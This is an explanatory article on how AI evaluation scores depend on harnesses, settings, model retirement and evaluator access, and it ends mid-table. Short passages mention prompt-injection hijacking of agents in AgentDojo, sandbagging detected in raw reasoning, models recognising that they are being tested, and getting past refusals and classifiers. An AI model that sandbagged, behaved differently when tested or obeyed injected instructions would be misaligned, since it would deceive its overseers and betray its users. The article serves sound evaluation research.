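NAAIMES advises evaluators always to score outputs the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Using the same harness for every model is better for comparing them, although it is not completely neutral. If the harness discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to build on that reasoning loses more than one trained to write everything in its notes. A harness tailored to one model shows what that model can reach, but the score then also depends on the work of whoever built the harness.

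The confusion arose because many people compared the 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's launch announcement with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a very large improvement. The same article reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, cleared every level. A near-perfect score in a tailored harness is therefore poor evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than its rivals at these games.

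For a programmer choosing a model, the higher score may still be more useful, because any customer can use the same API features. ARC Prize now reports both results with separate labels.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond are mostly not much higher than other evaluators', despite the many ways to raise a score. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own results for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025, one from each developer. GPT-5 scored 85.7 per cent according to OpenAI and 84.5 according to Epoch AI. For Grok 4 the figures were 87.5 and 87.0. The most by which a developer's score exceeded Epoch AI's was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant.

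This is good evidence against large, routine exaggeration on that benchmark, but the test could easily miss small exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points include variation from the choice of benchmark questions, even though both sides used the same ones. The test would have flagged a developer's score only if it were about 4 to 6 points too high. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were above Epoch AI's. The average excess was only about one point, which could come from chance or slightly better settings.

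There are exceptions. Anthropic reported 65 per cent for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55 per cent over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI suspects that different settings caused the gap, but says the exact cause is hard to find because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

Agreement is also less reassuring if the evaluator used the developer's score to debug the test. An evaluator who gets 70 per cent when the developer got 80 may fix a bad setup by looking for faults until the scores match. But if the developer's score is too low, the evaluator would not be prompted to look for faults, and if it is too high, the evaluator might keep changing settings that were fine. The evaluator should therefore fix only faults that are visible in the logs, and report the scores from both before and after the repairs.

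### When institutes run the same test

The three institutes that tested Llama 3.1 405B also gave it GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Singapore got 89.9 per cent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted answers and to the limit on reasoning tokens. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. If the institutes had published separately, readers could not have known that the 6.5-point gap was mostly a fault in the software.

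In a later exercise, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia started from an agreed setup. They ran two open models in Inspect on two sets of hacking tasks, with the same temperature, token limit and tools, and ten attempts per task. Each then changed one thing at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither changing the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect on success.

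The changes were mild, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the large scaffold effects on coding benchmarks. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python, Python itself stayed installed, and the agents started it from the command line. This took more tokens. On the easier tasks, one model used 13 times as many as before and the other 120 times as many. The confidence intervals were also wide. On the same tasks, one model's average success fell from 67.5 to 62.0 per cent with one of the alternative prompts, and a difference of that size could be real.

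Temperature mattered for one model, whose success fell at higher values. The other hardly changed, probably because its top_p and top_k settings excluded unlikely tokens at every temperature. (The sensitive model is Model E in the report's detailed results but Model F in its closing summary. The data support Model E.) So an evaluator who copies only the temperature from someone else's test can get a different result.

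Faults in the test environment were common. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's, although these faults didn't necessarily cause the failures. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py. An institute that had corrected the name in its own copy of the task would have got a higher score.

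*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and customer-service tasks in which an agent might reveal sensitive information by accident. Institutes in Singapore and South Korea agreed on the tasks and the main features of the setup in 2026, but deliberately wrote separate software to run them. In the Korean version, the agent had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in the Singaporean version, the software passed messages between the agent and the user. None of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely.

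If two pipelines show the same weakness in a model, a bug in one institute's software is unlikely to be the cause. Two pipelines are less useful for comparing exact percentages, because they differ in so many ways.

### METR changes its harness

METR ran into the same question within its own organisation. It had used Vivaria, a harness it built in 2023, and moved to Inspect for the estimates it published in January 2026. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. To see what the move had changed, METR (2026) compared five models on the same older set of tasks in both harnesses:

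| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the largest change in minutes, but a task-by-task comparison found no significant difference for it. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompt, and that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit them slightly better.

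The effect was small and did not persist on METR's new set of tasks, where o3 reached 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. GPT-5's published estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed both the tasks and the harness, but METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. Changing the harness need not affect the score much if the rest of the setup stays close to the original.

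### Diagnosing an eight-point gap

In this invented example, evaluators A and B test the same open model on the same 200 questions, asking each question once. A reports 156 correct answers (78 per cent) and B reports 140 (70 per cent). They used different hosts and prompts, and both are willing to share their logs.

They first confirm that the model version, the questions and the answer key are the same. Then they look for questions that the model had no fair chance of getting right. B's log shows that six requests failed because of rate limits, and B's software marked them wrong. B resends them, and the model gets four right.

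Next, B marks the saved replies again with A's scorer. Three correct answers had been in bold type, and B's scorer had missed them.

Five other replies in B's log stop mid-sentence, all at the same length, because B's host allows only 8,000 tokens per reply. B reruns these five questions on A's host, which has a higher limit, and the model gets four right. The other replies ended before the limit, so B doesn't rerun them.

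So far the search has only helped B, because nobody has looked for errors that raised A's score. When they check the answers marked correct for A, they find one reply in which the model considered option C and then chose D. A's scorer had recorded C, the right answer, so A loses a mark when the error is corrected. The scorer makes no such mistake on B's replies.

| Correction | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
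| As first reported | 156 | 140 | 8.0 points |
| B repeats the failed requests | 156 | 144 | 6.0 points |
| B uses A's scorer | 156 | 147 | 4.5 points |
| B repeats the replies that were cut off | 156 | 151 | 2.5 points |
| A corrects the wrongly accepted answer | 155 | 151 | 2.0 points |

The remaining 2-point difference may be chance. Suppose that 14 questions are now right only in A's run and 10 only in B's. The paired calculation gives a margin of error of 4.8 points, which is larger than the difference.

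How much of the gap B attributes to each cause depends partly on the order in which B makes the corrections. B's prompt asked for a detailed explanation, which made the replies longer. If B had switched to A's shorter prompt first, the five long replies might have fitted within the limit, and B would have blamed the prompt for those lost points. The long replies and the low limit together caused the loss.

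To find out whether the host or the prompt accounts for a small part of the remaining gap, A and B would have to run all 200 questions several times with A's prompt on both hosts, then several times with both prompts on one host. They don't need these extra runs if they only want to know whether the model scores nearer 70 or 80 per cent.

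## Can an outsider reproduce or check a published result?

Evaluators A and B could explain most of their eight-point gap because each had the other's logs. An outsider usually has only a percentage in a paper and perhaps a link to some code.

Suppose a paper reports that model X solves 78 per cent of a benchmark and model Y 74 per cent. An outsider can check this in three ways:

- Run the original code again on the same models. This shows whether the result recurs, but a bug in the code will recur too.
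- Write a new implementation from the paper's description. If X still beats Y, the finding probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the original software.
- Recompute the result from the preserved records of the original run, without calling either model. This is claim replay. It shows whether the recorded answers really give 78 and 74, and whether another reasonable scoring rule would reverse the order. It can't show what the models would do if somebody asked them again.

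### Running the same code again

An Inspect task depends on the harness, the task's code, a dataset, often some containers, and a model on somebody's server. Any of these can change independently.

The harness changes most often. The download page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 93 versions between 3 January and 26 September 2026. Most releases probably don't change ordinary scores, but some do. According to its changelog, Inspect has rejected blank answer options since 31 October because they could shift the letters of the other options. Before then, a test with a blank option could have compared the model's letter with the wrong answer.

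Tasks in Inspect Evals have their own versions, such as 3-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could affect results, such as a new prompt or a corrected scorer, and the letter changes when users have to call the task differently.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, as an example. Version 4-B, from February 2026, raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. A tester who ran GPT-4o on version 3-A and GPT-5 on 4-B would have given the newer model more time. The tester can fix this by rerunning GPT-4o on 4-B, or by installing 3-A and running GPT-5 on it.

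Neither remedy is permanent. OpenAI plans to shut down two dated versions of GPT-4o in January 2027, after which nobody will be able to rerun them through its standard API. The old task works only while its data is available, and version 3-A was made because a competition had become unavailable.

According to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, results are comparable when two logs have the same task version, but the task version only reflects changes to the task. The blank-option fix was in the harness, so two runs could have the same task version and still score the same answers differently. Inspect's logs also record software package versions, which are worth comparing too.

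### When the model has gone

OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and o3 on 11 December 2026. After that date, an outsider won't be able to repeat Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 Pro in the app and through the API. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule, and may give only about two weeks for previews. It gave three months' notice for the two versions of GPT-4o, and peer review of a paper can easily take longer than that.

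In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) extracted model names from the abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2022 and March 2026 and looked up each model's retirement date. In 42 per cent of 8,931 mentions, the model had retired by publication or was due to retire within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

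The share is probably higher by now. The study treated GPT-4o, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the mentions, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI announced one in October. Wolfrath and colleagues also left out abstracts that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because those names don't identify the exact model. On the other hand, they read only the abstracts, and some of those papers may give the exact version in the full text.

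Open models are safer for reproducing results, because anyone can keep a copy. But a tester who relies on a host can still lose access. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight model variants in its main results could no longer be queried in August 2026, because the host had retired them all on the same day in July. They include Gemma 3 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which other companies can host, but a rerun on a new host would add that host's own effects on the results.

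Model retirement is only one reason published results become hard to reproduce. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined research packages with a badge from the Association for Computing Machinery that certifies them as reusable. A year after the evaluation, half no longer met the association's requirements. Retirement was the only cause directly linked to language models, and the other causes can affect any research software.

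### When the benchmark changes

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, having found errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

Epoch AI deserves credit for making corrections on this scale, but they make older results hard to compare with new ones. In May, the AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 private Tier 4 problems. The new version of the benchmark has only 41, some of them corrected, so a model that solves 23 of those has not exactly matched the older system. Nobody can convert an old score by adding a fixed number of points either, because an error in a problem doesn't necessarily change a model's mark.

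Epoch AI can re-mark a saved answer if it corrected only the answer key, but if it changed the question, the model has to answer again. Epoch AI has kept the first version available, so a reader can at least see which version an old score belongs to. A published score should include the benchmark version, even if there has been only one so far.

### Writing the test afresh

Most of Inspect Evals consists of new implementations of other people's published benchmarks. In July 2025, Abbas and colleagues described how contributors checked these implementations. A contributor ran a leading model and compared its score with the one from the original implementation. The scores had to agree within 5 per cent, and a larger difference required an investigation.

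Such differences were fairly common because authors often hadn't published settings such as the temperature or the exact API endpoint. The software engineering study found that only a third of papers reported the temperature. A contributor who has to guess a setting can't tell whether a lower score comes from the guess or from a mistake in the new code.

Contributors were supposed to use the whole dataset where possible. But testing costs money, so they often used a random subset, capped at $100 or 10 to 20 per cent of the data. With so few questions, a match within 5 per cent is weak evidence.

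Take a benchmark of 200 questions on which the reference score is 77 per cent. A 20 per cent subset has 40 questions, and the standard error is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 40) ≈ 0.067

If "5 per cent" means five percentage points, a correct implementation would pass only slightly more than half the time. A faulty one that lowers the model's score by 8 points would pass about a third of the time. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the correct version would nearly always pass, and the faulty one would pass about 2 per cent of the time.

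The rule also depends on how the benchmark combines its scores. BBEH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and its authors use a harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count most:

H = 23 / (1 / (x₁ + 0.01) + ... + 1 / (x₂₃ + 0.01))

Here x₁ to x₂₃ are the task scores, and the 0.01 prevents a single zero from making the whole mean zero. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) compared the original GPT-4o results with those of the Inspect version. The harmonic mean was higher in Inspect (7.9 per cent, against 6.0 in the original), but the ordinary mean was lower (22.1 per cent, against 22.8). Both differences are within five percentage points, but 7.9 is about 32 per cent more than 6.0, so the harmonic mean would fail a test that allowed a relative difference of 5 per cent.

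Comparing results question by question is much more informative than comparing two totals, because faults can cancel out in a total. For agents, it helps to compare the setups before looking at the scores. *scbench inspect evals*, which moved a benchmark of single-cell biology tasks to Inspect, ran 13 tasks in both the old and the new setup. One difference between the setups was whether Python kept its variables between steps. If every command starts a new Python session, an agent that expects its data to be in memory will fail or waste steps loading it again. The port therefore includes an automatic test that compares its prompts, tools and resource limits with those of the original.

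Abbas and colleagues also required contributors to read the logs when an agent completed none of its tasks, in case an obvious fault had stopped it. Two broken implementations can both produce a score of zero, so matching scores would not reveal the fault.

### Who checks the code in Inspect Evals?

Until spring 2026, Inspect Evals' maintainers reviewed each new evaluation and added it to one shared package. By the time they stopped, the collection had grown to more than 120 implementations. *About the Register* explains that they stopped because different evaluations needed conflicting versions of other software, and because checking every submission thoroughly took so much effort that it discouraged people from contributing.

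Since 8 May 2026, authors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories. They submit a short file, and Inspect Evals lists the evaluation in a public register with a link to one exact version (a commit) of the code. Users install each evaluation separately, so an update to one can't break another.

The checks are lighter than before. According to Inspect Evals, software confirms that the repository is public, that the commit exists and that no other evaluation has the same name. Claude then reads the code to check that the task has a dataset and a scorer, that the description is accurate and that the code does nothing dangerous, such as stealing passwords. A maintainer can overrule Claude's objections.

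The listed checks don't include a comparison with a reference score. The maintainers still publish guidelines on validity and scoring, but authors no longer have to follow them to have an evaluation listed. Authors can add a table of results, and later changing only that table doesn't trigger another review by Claude. The maintainers plan to show users how well each evaluation meets the guidelines, so users can decide for themselves.

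A place in the register is therefore evidence that the code exists and looks like a working Inspect task, but not that the scores are right. To check the scores, a user has to read some transcripts and look for an independent result, as with any other code from the internet. Abbas and colleagues had warned that a mistake in a central collection could spread to everyone who used it. The register reduces that danger for new evaluations, but fewer people will now have checked them for mistakes.

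The link to a commit stops working if the author deletes the repository, so anyone who relies on a registered evaluation should keep a copy of the code.

The older evaluations are still in the shared package. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires anyone who repairs one to test the change and run the evaluation on a few samples, but the maintainers no longer enforce their old code-quality checklist for these evaluations. Generality Labs accepts code only from people it has approved, so other users who find a fault have to open an issue and upload logs that show it. This is reasonable, because a log lets the maintainers see the fault without paying to reproduce it.

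### Recomputing a claim from old records

Qin and Tong tried to find out how many evaluations in the collection would allow claim replay. They started with the 129 candidates in one commit and excluded five. They had already studied one of the five, and the other four downloaded something that could change without notice. OSWorld, for instance, fetched a font archive that its owner could replace at any time.

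For each of the remaining 124 evaluations, the researchers looked for a published result and the records needed to recompute it. They succeeded with 14 and stopped at the other 110. For 103 of those stops, they give a breakdown by the first thing that was missing:

| First thing missing | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Source code or results that could be tied together reliably | 47 |
| Answers from several systems to the same questions | 35 |
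| The judge model's decisions, together with the answers it judged | 9 |
| Something else, such as a rule for missing results | 12 |

The other seven stops were in a separate random sample of ten. An evaluation may lack several things, so supplying the first missing one would not always be enough.

A stop means that Qin and Tong couldn't find enough public evidence to recompute the old claim under their strict rules. They didn't count records in private storage, and they didn't let a new run replace a missing old one. The evaluation may still be sound, since the code may run today and the old score may be correct. The paper is a preprint, and the researchers used AI tools to support the audits, though they report making the final decisions themselves. They don't present 14 out of 124 as a success rate for AI evaluations in general.

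Replay doesn't always need a full log. For BBEH, the researchers had only a table of rounded scores and the number of questions in each task. They could still work out how many questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, because only one whole number fitted each score.

Their best example is AgentDojo, the evaluation they had excluded from the 124 because they had already studied it. It tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material that the agent reads. The score is the percentage of attacks that succeed, so lower is better. Qin and Tong calculated it in five ways from the same outcomes:

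| Way of counting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| All runs included | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Average over shared groups of tasks | 1.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Conditional on the agent's usefulness | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| Worst group of tasks | 3.8% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

Claude comes first every time. Gemini comes second in the first three rows and last in the other two.

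The same results can make a different model look safer if we count only the runs in which the agent also completed its user's task. In an invented example, 20 of 100 attacks succeed against model G and 27 of 100 against model M, so G looks safer. G completes the task in 50 runs, and the attack succeeds in 16 of them (32 per cent). M completes it in 76 runs, and the attack succeeds in 15 of them (about 20 per cent), so M looks safer when only these runs are counted.

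Counting every attack makes more sense if the concern is total harm, because a password can be stolen whether or not the agent completes its task. The conditional figure also has some use, since a user may be slower to notice an attack when the task is completed. Qin and Tong accept only the first two rows for their main analysis and class the other three as disputed. The whole order stays the same under the two accepted rules, so the reversal depends on accepting a disputed one.

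They express the general idea as a set of answers:

I = { q(V(f, D)) : f in F }

D is the preserved evidence and F is the collection of scoring rules under consideration. V(f, D) is the result under one rule f, and q is the question, such as "Who came first?" If every rule in F gives the same answer, the set of answers has one member and the claim holds for F. The five AgentDojo rules all give the same answer to who came first, but they produce two different full orders.

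Adding a rule can only leave this set unchanged or make it larger. A critic can therefore undermine almost any ranking by including enough peculiar rules, and an author can protect one by including very few. On BEIR SciFact, a test of scientific search, the winner was the same under five rules but varied when Qin and Tong tried all 25 combinations that the software offered. Somebody has to decide which rules are reasonable, preferably before seeing how each one affects the ranking.

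AgentDojo may also make winners look more stable than they usually are, because the researchers chose it deliberately rather than at random. Three evaluations from their random sample allowed replay, and in all three the winner depended on the scoring rule, though three cases are far too few to estimate a general rate. One of the three was TheAgentCompany, with 34 office tasks. A run with Claude Haiku 4.5 earned more partial credit than one with Claude Sonnet 4, by 36 per cent to 22, but Sonnet 4 completed five tasks and Haiku 4.5 only four.

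Records can also reveal mistakes in the original analysis. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* re-examined seven of its own claims and assumptions about how consistently language models describe the structure of a prompt. Only one remained strongly supported, and all the failures were found without new data. All 293 raw records and the scripts are public, so readers can repeat those checks even though half of the main models are no longer available from the host.

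### What public logs solve and what they leak

An outsider with a complete Inspect log can fix a scorer that rejects answers in bold type, count failed requests, compare two models question by question, and look for cheating. None of this requires access to the model. Most published evaluations don't include such a log.

An Inspect log records each mark, but a reader also needs a note stating which runs went into a published table and why any were left out.

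An Inspect log can also be wrong. Before version 0.3.284, released in October 2026, a model's recorded inputs and outputs could change if an agent later edited a message. Anyone who checks somebody else's logs should use version 0.3.287 or later, because earlier versions could load and run a program file named in the log when rescoring it.

The main drawback of publishing logs is that the test questions and answers can end up in training data or in an agent's search results. Agent transcripts can also contain passwords, the names of internal machines or the steps of a working cyberattack. In a manual test, a screenshot may show the tester's name and the titles of earlier chats.

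Epoch AI publishes logs for FrontierMath's public questions, of which there are only 12. The logs show the exact prompt and how the model uses its tools, but the published scores normally come from the private questions, so an outsider can't recompute them. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the private questions.

An evaluator with a private test can publish the mark for each question under a meaningless identifier. Outsiders could then recalculate the averages and margins of error and make paired comparisons, but they would still have to trust the questions, the answer key and the scorer. The evaluator could let one or two independent people read the full log, and could publish the log's hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. If the file changes, the code changes, so the evaluator can later prove that nobody has altered the log since publishing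 the hash, though not that the log was right in the first place.

Evaluators should normally publish the full log of a benchmark run unless there is a reason for secrecy. They often shouldn't publish logs from tests of dangerous capabilities, so readers of those results will have to rely more on the evaluator's reputation.

### Common formats for results

Even public results are hard to combine if they are in different formats. Abbas and colleagues proposed a shared database of trusted logs, partly so that organisations wouldn't keep paying for the same runs. They also wanted a common procedure for private tests, because access restrictions differ between benchmarks.

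Every Eval Ever provides part of this. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched it in February 2026. Batzner, Nelaturu and Stachura (2026) describe it as a single file format for results from harnesses, papers and leaderboards, with programs that convert existing results to that format. By June, its database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

The format can store the model's reply to each question, but doesn't require it. A record without the replies still makes a score easier to find and compare, but nobody can use it to mark the answers again. So the size of the database is a poor guide to how many of its results an outsider could check.

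Hugging Face started a related service in the same month. According to *Community Evals*, anyone can report a score for a participating benchmark, and the benchmark's owner specifies the test in a file based on Inspect's format. Readers can run this specification, but they would still need the original settings and software versions to repeat a particular score. A score on a model's page can link to the full Every Eval Ever record.

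NIST said in January 2026 that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge, and that is probably still true. The formats exist, but no rule requires evaluators to fill in the most important parts. Testers whose only records are on OpenAI's hosted Evals platform have until 30 November 2026 to copy them elsewhere.

### What to archive

For a run with a harness, keep:

- the exact claim, the runs it is based on, and the rules for failed requests, missing marks and repeated answers
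- the original logs of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with any corrected marks in a separate copy
- the task's code and version, and a list of the exact versions of Inspect and all other packages
- a copy of the questions and the answer key, with the benchmark's version
- the containers themselves, or identifiers that can't later point to something else
- the model's full name, the host, the dates and the settings that the host received, including defaults
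- the judge model's name, its instructions and every mark it gave
- for an agent, the version of the scaffold and the files or system state that the scorer examined

For a manual run, keep:

- the claim, the prompts and the grading rule, in a file dated before the first question
- every reply in full, with the notes on the app, account, settings and attempts that the tester made while collecting it, and the country
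- evidence of the mode for each question, such as the screenshots in the Deep Think test
- a copy of the maker's release notes from those days, because the app may not show a version number
- copies of the web pages that an answer cites, since those pages can change too
- each grader's original marks, the list that links the shuffled replies to the models, and a note on how the graders settled disagreements

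## What can outside evaluators learn when access is restricted?

A careful archive lets other people check an evaluation, but it can only contain what the evaluator was able to see. Some outside evaluators have only a developer's published reports about a model, while others work in the developer's office. Evaluators with more access can support stronger claims, but the developer usually also has more say over what they publish.

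### What anyone can reach

Evaluators with the least access have only published documents, such as a system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and its own safety tests. They can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and an evaluator can raise objections like these with little more than the document itself.

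Documents are much weaker evidence about anything the developer left out. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator with only the public version could not have discovered this.

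Evaluators who test a model through a chat app can learn what the app's users get. Epoch AI could test Deep Think by hand, but only the version in the Gemini app, which Google called a "variation" of the model that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google reported that the public version scored 61 per cent on that contest, which is bronze standard, and that the gold-medal models scored 83 per cent. Test results for the public version would therefore have understated the capabilities Google already had.

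With a public API, an evaluator can also repeat questions, control settings and keep complete logs. This access was enough for Epoch AI to check developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond. API tests support claims about the model that customers can buy, including its refusals.

### Why a refusal says little about capability

OpenAI gives only approved users access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, and the public version refuses requests for that kind of work. Suppose a tester gives a restricted model 100 hacking tasks, and it refuses 90, completes eight and fails two. The score is 8 per cent, but without the refusals the model's success rate could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent. The tester can't assume it would be 80 per cent, the rate on the ten tasks the model attempted, because those tasks are probably not typical of the rest.

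A refusal can come from the model, which learned in training to decline certain requests, or from a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks forbidden content. Neither necessarily removes the model's ability to do what was requested, so someone who bypasses the safeguard or steals the model may still be able to use that ability.

Refusals support the claim that a user who asks plainly for this help won't get it, though a persistent user might. Raconteur reports that AISI tested 22 models with 1.8 million attempts to misuse them and found all of them vulnerable. AISI didn't name the models when it published those findings, so a customer couldn't use the results to choose a safer one.

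### Testing before release and without safeguards

Developers give some evaluators access to a model before its public release. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports one such case, in which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38 per cent on Tier 4. Early results can reveal faults while the developer still has time to fix them. But they apply to the version tested, and the developer may change the model or its safeguards before release, so it is worth repeating a few questions on the public version.

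OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access evaluators received and the terms they accepted. For GPT-5, they received early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before release. Some could read the model's raw reasoning and look for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In exchange, they signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts count an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, so results from a checkpoint that is never released could stay secret. A developer that must approve a publication's accuracy could also delay an unwelcome finding.

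Testing a model without safeguards comes closer to measuring its underlying capability. Evaluators of cybersecurity and biological risks tested OpenAI's models with and without safeguards. If a model completes 60 per cent of a set of tasks without safeguards and 5 per cent with them, the first figure is evidence of what it can do and the difference is evidence of how much the safeguards block. An evaluator who had only the 5 per cent figure couldn't tell whether the model was weak or the safeguards were effective.

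AISI had this kind of access in the cyber tests that led to its incident on the open internet. OpenAI pointed out that the setup differed from ordinary deployment. A score from such a setup is relevant to someone worried about stolen models or broken safeguards, but it is a poor estimate of what a subscriber could do. Even with this access, a low score doesn't prove that the model is incapable of the task.

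### Working inside the company

Outside evaluators can't tell from a finished model how its developer trained it, how staff used it before release or whether anybody was monitoring it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that some risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

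The argument is persuasive for claims about a company's monitoring or its unreleased models, but outside evaluators can find out how well a public model answers science questions without working inside OpenAI.

Access to staff and internal records can start small. METR received some unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees when it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went considerably further. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. METR could not have supported these conclusions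 by testing released models through an API.

Readers can't check much of METR's assessment, though. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions matter because, as METR acknowledges, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have reached a different estimate.

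Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is serious, but it also suits a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

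### When outsiders can't use the model at all

If a developer withholds a model altogether, evaluators can still read its system card, send the developer a test to run, or test an older model.

Outside evaluators who can only read about a developer's tests learn more if the developer also shares its methods. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether a criminal could retrain it to be dangerous. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI gave outside reviewers records of its tests and asked for recommendations. Over several weeks, their comments led to changes in the retraining process. OpenAI recorded which suggestions it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewers can find a bad method this way, but they still depend on the developer to run the experiments honestly and show them the relevant results.

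For a sealed test, the evaluator puts the questions, settings and scorer in one package, publishes its hash and asks the developer to run it and return the complete logs. The hash doesn't prove that the developer used the right model, or that it didn't run the test several times and return only the best result. The developer can also read the questions, because the model has to receive them as readable text. The evaluator should therefore use new questions and treat them as no longer secret afterwards. An observer on site could watch the run, but that requires some inside access.

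A restricted model's predecessor is often easier to test, and METR used its earlier measurements of Claude models as background for its 2025 review. A dangerous ability in a predecessor is good reason to worry about its successor. But progress between versions can be abrupt, as it was on ARC-AGI-3 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a predecessor's low score is only weak evidence that its successor lacks the ability.

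### Who pays the evaluator?

Epoch AI kept editorial control of the Deep Think report that Google commissioned, and the report includes unfavorable findings, such as false citations and failed proofs. But the customer still decides whether to commission a report, on which model and when. Epoch AI also offers these evaluations as a service to developers, so it has an interest in repeat business.

Evaluators who charge no fee still depend on developers for access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies have supplied it with access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. A developer could withdraw that access after an unwelcome report. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

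An evaluator's other business with the developer may be a bigger problem than the evaluation fee. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule is sensible because a consulting company that upset the developer could lose far more than the evaluation contract.

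### Looking for an advantage with held-out problems

Because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has some of its private problems, it could in principle have trained its models on them. Epoch AI checks for this with a held-out set, which consists of problems that it hasn't given to OpenAI. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20. In its manual run of January 2026, Epoch AI got these results for GPT-5.2 Pro:

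| Problems | Solved | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
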